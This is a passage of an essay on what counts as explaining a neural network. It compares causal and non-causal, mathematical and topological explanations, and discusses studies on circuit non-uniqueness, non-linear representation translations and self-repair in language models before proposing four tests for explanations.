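|---|---|
| In this run, the two-unit network returns 3 | Patching h1 |
| The two-unit network never returns a negative number in an ordinary run | Editing an output weight |
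| This head's attention weights add up to 1 in every ordinary run | Replacing softmax |
| Training this model put its sinks on the first token | Training it on different data |
| Softmax always returns weights that add up to 1 | Nothing |
| No network with one unit per layer can separate class A from class B | Nothing |

Patching can test the first claim but not the next three, because it leaves the weights, architecture and training unchanged. Researchers can overcome this limit by changing one of these instead.

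No intervention can change whether the last two claims are true, even with better tools, although they look similar to claims that interventions can affect. If we replace softmax in an attention head, that head's attention weights may no longer add up to 1, but softmax still returns weights that do. If we add a second unit to a layer, the network may be able to separate the two classes, but it no longer has one unit per layer, so the claim doesn't apply to it.

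An explanation can therefore be causal even if patching can't test it. The explanation of why the sink is on the first token cites the training data, and patching the finished model can't show what different data would have done. An explanation can also be causal even if it includes something that nobody could change. When we explain the output of a single run by saying that h1 was 3 and h2 was 0, we rely on 3 + 0 being 3, but a machine still had to carry out the addition. The explanation of why y is never negative is different because, once the weights and the form of ReLU are fixed, no further process has to happen for it to be true.

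## How causal and non-causal explanations fail

A flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow 10 metres long when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Given the angle, we can work out the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the length. But the height explains the length, not the other way round. This example, which the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger gave in 1966, became a standard objection to the view that explaining a fact means deriving it from laws.

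Craver and Povich (2017) raise the same objection to Lange in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*. In Lange's example, a mother can't share 23 strawberries equally among three children because 3 doesn't divide 23. If she did share her strawberries equally, it follows that she didn't have 23. But nobody would say that she didn't have 23 *because* she shared them equally. Similarly, if someone had walked over every bridge in Königsberg exactly once, it would follow that either none or two of the land masses had an odd number of bridges, but the walk wouldn't explain why the town had built its bridges that way.

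In *A conventionalist account of distinctively mathematical explanation*, Povich gives a method for constructing such reversals. We swap the fact to be explained with the empirical fact that explains it, then negate both. The result is always a valid argument, because "if A, then B" implies "if not B, then not A". Lange holds that more necessary facts explain less necessary ones, but this doesn't exclude the reversals, since the original and reversed arguments use the same theorem. Craver and Povich think that treating the reversed arguments as explanations confuses a reason to believe something with an explanation of it. For example, a fossil is a reason to believe that an animal existed, but it doesn't explain why the animal did.

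### Does success explain the number of units?

Explanations of networks can be reversed too. No network with one unit per layer can separate the two classes in Olah's one-dimensional example, so if a network does separate them, we can infer that some layer has at least two units. But the network's success doesn't explain why it has those units. It has them because an engineer chose its size before training, when it still classified badly.

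In some cases a network's success does help to explain its size. The engineer may have chosen two units because she knew that one would fail, or a program may have tried thousands of architectures and kept the ones that worked. The theorem then contributes to the explanation only through a decision or a selection process, both of which are causes. (Craver and Povich set aside cases where someone acts on purpose.) When the proof about attention sinks helps to explain a trained model, the selection process is training.

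*Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020) reports Lange's reply to the reversals. He argues that the empirical fact in a genuine explanation is part of what makes up the task or arrangement in question, but in a reversal it isn't. Craver and Povich had considered a similar reply. In Lange's example, Terry can't untie his shoelace because it has a trefoil knot in it. In the reversal, the lace has no trefoil knot because Terry untied it. If we ask why there is no trefoil knot in *the shoelace that Terry untied*, the untying becomes part of what the question is about. Craver and Povich see no principled way to say that the knot belongs to the arrangement and the untying doesn't.

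The distinction is easier to draw for networks. A network's number of units is part of what makes it the network it is, while its accuracy also depends on a dataset outside it. But this difference is about how networks are made rather than what is necessary, so it supports Craver and Povich's view that necessity alone doesn't determine an explanation's direction. They think the direction comes from *ontic* facts, meaning facts about causes, parts or other relations in the world.

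Others disagree. Kostić and Khalifa (2021), in *The Directionality of Topological Explanations*, use examples from neuroscience to argue that an account of explanation can rule out reversals without requiring a causal or similar relation behind every explanation. Kostić and Pincock (2026), in *Non-causal Explanations of Social and Biological Networks*, consider both an ontic and a pragmatic approach viable.

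Interventions provide a simpler answer. If we shine a lamp on the shadow, it disappears, but the flagpole is still 10 metres high. Similarly, if we put one input in both of Olah's classes, no network can classify everything correctly, but a network with two units still has two units. If we restore the data and remove a unit, success becomes impossible again. The possibility of success therefore depends on the number of units and not the reverse, even though a theorem connects them. Anyone who accepts, as Gijsbers does, that interventions can reveal non-causal dependence can give this answer.

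Craver and Povich also point out that an ordinary causal explanation looks mathematical once we move the causes into the question. If the question already states the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and that light travels in straight lines, only trigonometry is left for the answer. Saatsi makes a similar point with the two one-kilogram objects.

### Kostić's schema

Rabiza judges explanations of networks by a schema from the philosopher Daniel Kostić. A *topological* property, in the sense used here, concerns either how the parts of something are connected or those features of its shape that survive stretching and bending. According to the schema, one thing's having a property F topologically explains another thing's having a property G exactly when four conditions hold:

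- **T1:** The first thing has F, and F is topological.
- **T2:** The second thing has G, and G is empirical.
- **T3:** If the first thing had some other property instead of F, the second would have some other property instead of G.
- **T4:** Pointing out that the first thing has F answers the question of why the second has G.

The two things are often the same object, such as a single network. The two properties may belong to different levels or to the same level, as when a feature of the whole network explains how it performs.

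The schema excludes the claim that success explains the number of units, but only because T1 requires the explaining fact to be topological, and success at a task isn't. That shows that the claim isn't a *topological* explanation, but we wanted to show that it isn't an explanation at all. T4 could also exclude the claim, but only if we already know which facts answer which why-questions.

T3 is the hardest condition to meet in practice. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, but holding the needle still wouldn't prevent the storm. Similarly, a topological property of a network could correlate with its accuracy even if changing that property wouldn't change the accuracy.

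### Ten thousand random architectures

Rabiza applies the schema to several studies of real networks. In 2019 Stier and Granitzer generated 10,000 random graphs with 50 to 500 nodes and 97 to 4,365 connections. They turned each graph into a network and trained it to recognise handwritten digits. The networks' accuracy correlated strongly with several features of the graphs, including how much *eccentricity* varied between nodes.

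A node's eccentricity is the number of steps to the node furthest from it. In a ring of five nodes, every node has an eccentricity of 2, so the variance is zero. In a chain of five, the eccentricities are 4, 3, 2, 3 and 4, and the variance is 0.56. A network with high variance has both short and long routes. Rabiza argues that short routes make training easier and long ones allow more processing, so a network with less variance would have been less accurate. He accepts this as support for T3.

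The support seems weak because the largest of these networks had about 45 times as many connections as the smallest, and size might affect both eccentricity and accuracy. To rule this out, researchers would have to rewire networks without changing their size, then retrain them.

### A circle of filters

Gabrielsson and Carlsson, also in 2019, did run an experiment, on image classifiers whose first layer consists of *filters*, small grids of weights that the network slides across the image. Many trained filters detect edges at particular angles. If we rotate an edge detector through a full turn, we get the original back, so the detectors for all angles form a circle in the space of possible filters. Networks in which this circle was clearer tended to be more accurate on new data.

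The researchers then trained otherwise identical networks on handwritten digits, with the first-layer filters fixed to an ideal circle, fixed to random values, or learned in training. On photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had seen, those with the ideal circle were substantially more accurate than the others. Rabiza considers this some of the clearest experimental evidence in the field, but adds that it shows only that introducing the circle helps, because nobody removed the circle from a network that had already learned it.

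Another problem is that the experiment changed more than the topology. Suppose we shuffle the nine weights of every 3 × 3 filter in the same way. The distance between any two filters stays the same, so they still form the same circle, but they no longer detect edges. If networks with shuffled filters did no better than networks with random ones, then the circle didn't make the difference and is just the shape that edge detectors happen to form.

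### Predicting accuracy without a test

In 2020 Corneanu and colleagues used topology to estimate how accurate a network would be on new images, without testing it on any. They built a graph of each trained network by connecting units whose activations correlated, and looked for holes in the graph. For example, four units form a loop if each is connected to two neighbours but not to the unit opposite. When we lower the correlation required for a connection, the opposite units become connected too and the loop fills in. Networks whose holes lasted longer as the required correlation fell tended to have a smaller gap between their accuracy on training data and on new data. The method predicted test accuracy with errors between 4.6% and 8.45%.

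This could be very useful to someone who has no spare labelled data, but a barometer is also useful for predicting storms, and it doesn't cause them. Nobody has shown that changing the holes would change the accuracy. Rabiza points out that this would be difficult to show, because such features emerge from many activations at once and any intervention on them would change other properties.

In another of Rabiza's cases, researchers drew a map of how a network classified messages from internet discussion groups. Messages about atheism and religion formed scattered, overlapping clusters, and the network often confused them. But the map summarized the network's own predictions, so the clusters partly restate the errors they are supposed to explain.

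Rabiza concludes that many of these accounts are only candidate explanations. They suggest where to look for an explanation but don't establish that the topological property makes a difference.

### Are the best cases causal?

Some of the better-supported accounts look causal. In one example, a network uses a graph of friendships to predict that a new player will take up basketball, because many of his friends play ball games. Later programs test such claims by deleting connections from the graph and running the network again. These tests provide good evidence for T3, but they change the network's input, much like replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre".

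Rabiza replies to the general objection by saying that the topology still explains the result in such cases, and he allows that some explanations may be both causal and topological. He also says that topological properties don't come before what they explain. This isn't true of the random architectures. Stier and Granitzer fixed each graph before training, and the accuracy resulted from training. If eccentricity explains accuracy at all, it does so through a process, by affecting how signals and corrections travel through the network. The filters in Gabrielsson and Carlsson's experiment also came before what they are meant to explain.

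In *Decoupling Topological Explanations from Mechanisms*, Kostić and Khalifa (2023) give an account on which some topological explanations are mechanistic and others aren't. Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024) argue that even Lange's mathematical explanations are essentially causal. Among Rabiza's examples, the explanation of Olah's classifier rests on a theorem and is plausibly non-causal, but that classifier is a toy network. The explanations of larger networks rest on correlations, or on experiments whose results are causal.

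### Six circuits in four units

Causal explanations have a different weakness, because several of them can fit the same experiments. Consider a network that computes *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1. It has four hidden units:

- p = ReLU(a − b) and q = ReLU(b − a)
- u = ReLU(a + b) and w = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The network adds them up as p + q + u − 2w and answers 1 if the total is above ½.

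| a, b | p | q | u | w | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If we set u and w to zero, p and q still give the right answer every time by detecting when one input is on without the other. If we set p and q to zero instead, u and w also give the right answer every time by detecting when at least one input is on but not both. Six of the 15 possible circuits work on their own.

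Ablating one unit at a time is even more misleading. Setting p, q or u to zero never changes an answer, but setting w to zero does, because nothing then cancels the 2 from u when both inputs are 1. We might conclude that w is the only unit that matters, although p and q can do the whole task on their own.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in trained networks. They trained a network on XOR that was small enough for a computer to check every circuit, with two hidden layers of three units each. They tested two strategies that researchers use on larger models.

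One strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted each unit's values. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

In the other strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for units that match it under patching. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the same network and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

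They repeated this with other networks of different sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the number barely fell beyond four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

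### Do the rivals really conflict?

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they cite different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places. This seems too strict for the four-unit network, which contains both the circuit of p and q and the circuit of u and w. Both contribute to the total, so a researcher can correctly call either one a circuit for XOR, but not the only one.

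The criterion for a good circuit is also coarse, because it depends only on the final answer. Ablating p when a is 1 and b is 0 lowers the total from 2 to 1, so p contributes even though the answer stays the same. Patching is also a stricter test: if we replace p in that run with its value from the run on 0 and 0, both p and q are 0. An account based only on p and q predicts an answer of 0, but the network still answers 1. Stricter tests reduce the number of rivals, but Méloux and colleagues' 159 matches had all passed a patching test.

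They consider the pragmatic reply that having several explanations is harmless as long as each lets us predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities and make identical predictions. But rival circuits can make different predictions on new inputs. Suppose the four-unit network receives 3 and 1. The circuit of p and q gives a total of 2, so it predicts an answer of 1. The circuit of u and w gives 4 − 6 = −2, so it predicts 0. The full total is 0 and the network's answer is 0, so the first circuit's prediction is wrong.

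Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't decide between the two circuits either, because each has two units. Méloux and colleagues also found that they couldn't single out one explanation by simplicity in their experiments.

### Maps that learn the task

A causal model may fit a network only after researchers re-describe its activations, for instance by rotating them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any reversible change of description, however complicated. Their proof that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs it relies on these conditions:

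- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as with all sentences.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- For every output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to represent the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task.

Roughly, this is because the change of description can work like a lookup table. Each input produces different activations, so the table can have a separate entry for each one. For any answer the algorithm requires after a patch, some activations would make the network give that answer, and the table can supply them. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

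They also showed that such descriptions can be learned in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob found a mango. Bob gave it to", where the answer is "Ann". The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and trained a small reversible network to translate between each model's activations and the algorithm.

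The translation matched perfectly in untrained models of every size. Those models can't do the task, so the translation itself must have been doing it. On the pair-comparison task, complex translations reached over 80% in untrained networks. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations such as rotations, the match in the largest language model roughly followed the model's progress in training.

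One reply is therefore to allow only linear translations. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable in a pretrained language model that requires a non-linear translation, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences seem to store such variables non-linearly. The restriction works, but it relies on an assumption about how networks store information, which is what we were supposed to learn from patching. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to accept the assumption for the sentence task but admit that they can't justify it formally.

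Researchers can also test a translation on new cases, but those cases have to differ enough from the training examples. The complex translations worked on new sentences with familiar names, but the match was poor when the names hadn't appeared in training.

### Layers that compensate

Even an intervention that meets all of Woodward's conditions can mislead. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a language model with 7 billion parameters, recalls facts. They measured how strongly each layer's own output supported the model's answer, and how much the support for that answer fell when they ablated the layer. Some layers contributed a lot directly, yet removing them made little difference because later layers compensated. This *self-repair* typically restored about 70% of the output. It occurred even though the model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly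 switches off units during training and so encourages a network to develop backups.

Ablating a unit can understate its contribution when a later unit compensates. For example, suppose a unit m has the value 1, a later unit is r = ReLU(0.7 − 0.7m), and the score is m + r. Normally r is 0, so the whole score of 1 comes from m. If we ablate m by setting it to 0, r rises to 0.7 and the score falls by only 0.3.

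The ablation correctly measures how much the score would fall without m, but not how much of the score m produced in the ordinary run. Similarly, a hospital normally gets its electricity from the grid even if a generator starts during a power cut. To measure m's direct contribution, a researcher can ablate m while holding r at its ordinary value of 0, and the score then falls by 1.

So a small effect in an ablation isn't evidence that a component is idle. A careless experimenter might class h3 and m together, even though h3 was idle, with an output weight of zero, and m produced the whole output.

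### What the weights can settle

Reading the weights removes the confusion in both small networks. The weight of −0.7 from m to r shows, without any ablation, that r is a backup. In the XOR network, the total is the sum of p + q and u − 2w, each of which equals XOR when the inputs are 0 or 1, so the network uses both methods. The weights also explain why w is the only unit that looks necessary, since u gives a wrong answer for inputs 1 and 1 unless w cancels it.

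The weights also help us assess the many interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found. The unit u can be 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we draw the line between false and true between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if we draw it between 1 and 2, but the weights show that u simply adds its inputs. Some of the rival interpretations may likewise arise only when someone translates exact numbers into logic gates. The first XOR network that Méloux and colleagues trained had just 18 weights, apart from any added constants, so a person could write down exactly what every unit computes.

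A network's architecture can rule out some rival explanations without anyone reading its weights. For example, a network with equal attention can't perform the clock algorithm's multiplication before the ReLU layer, even if an experiment seems to show that it does. An untrained network's weights were set at random, before anyone chose a task, so if the network perfectly matches an algorithm for the task, the match must come from the translation between the two.

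A network's weights don't always determine a single explanation. A program that computes A(Bx) and one that computes (AB)x can use the same matrices but have different intermediate variables. The weights (1, −1) can be split in many ways, and researchers needed ablations to choose between the splits. In a large language model, nobody can yet read the weights well enough to find all the backup components.

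### Four tests

Each of these failures suggests a test, and the tests apply whether or not an explanation is causal.

| Test | Non-causal account that fails or may fail | Causal account that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Change the explained fact by another route. The explaining fact should stay the same. | A network has two units because it succeeds | h1 is 3 because y is 3 |
| Change the explaining fact and hold everything that varies with it fixed. The explained fact should change. | Varied eccentricity makes networks accurate (if size is responsible) | The whole score depends on m, tested while r is free to compensate |
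| Use the same method where the explanation can't be right. It should fail. | The circle of filters helps (if shuffled filters don't) | The model runs this algorithm, because a complex translation matches |
| Predict a case that played no part in finding the explanation. | Data in n dimensions needs n + 1 units | The translation for familiar names also works for new ones |

The entry for m is unusual because the explanation is true and only the experiment is at fault. With r held fixed, it passes.

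The explanation of why the original two-unit network never returns a negative number passes all four. Overwriting y with −10 leaves the weights unchanged. Changing one output weight to −1 makes negative outputs possible, and the proof correctly fails for the edited network because one of its premises is false. The proof also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

These tests don't guarantee a unique explanation. In the XOR network, "p and q contribute to the answer" and "u and w contribute to the answer" would both pass, and both are true. The third test is probably the easiest for researchers to add to their routine, since an untrained copy of a model takes almost no work to make. For a theorem, the difficulty is usually whether its assumptions match the network, as it was with the theorem about waves in modular addition.
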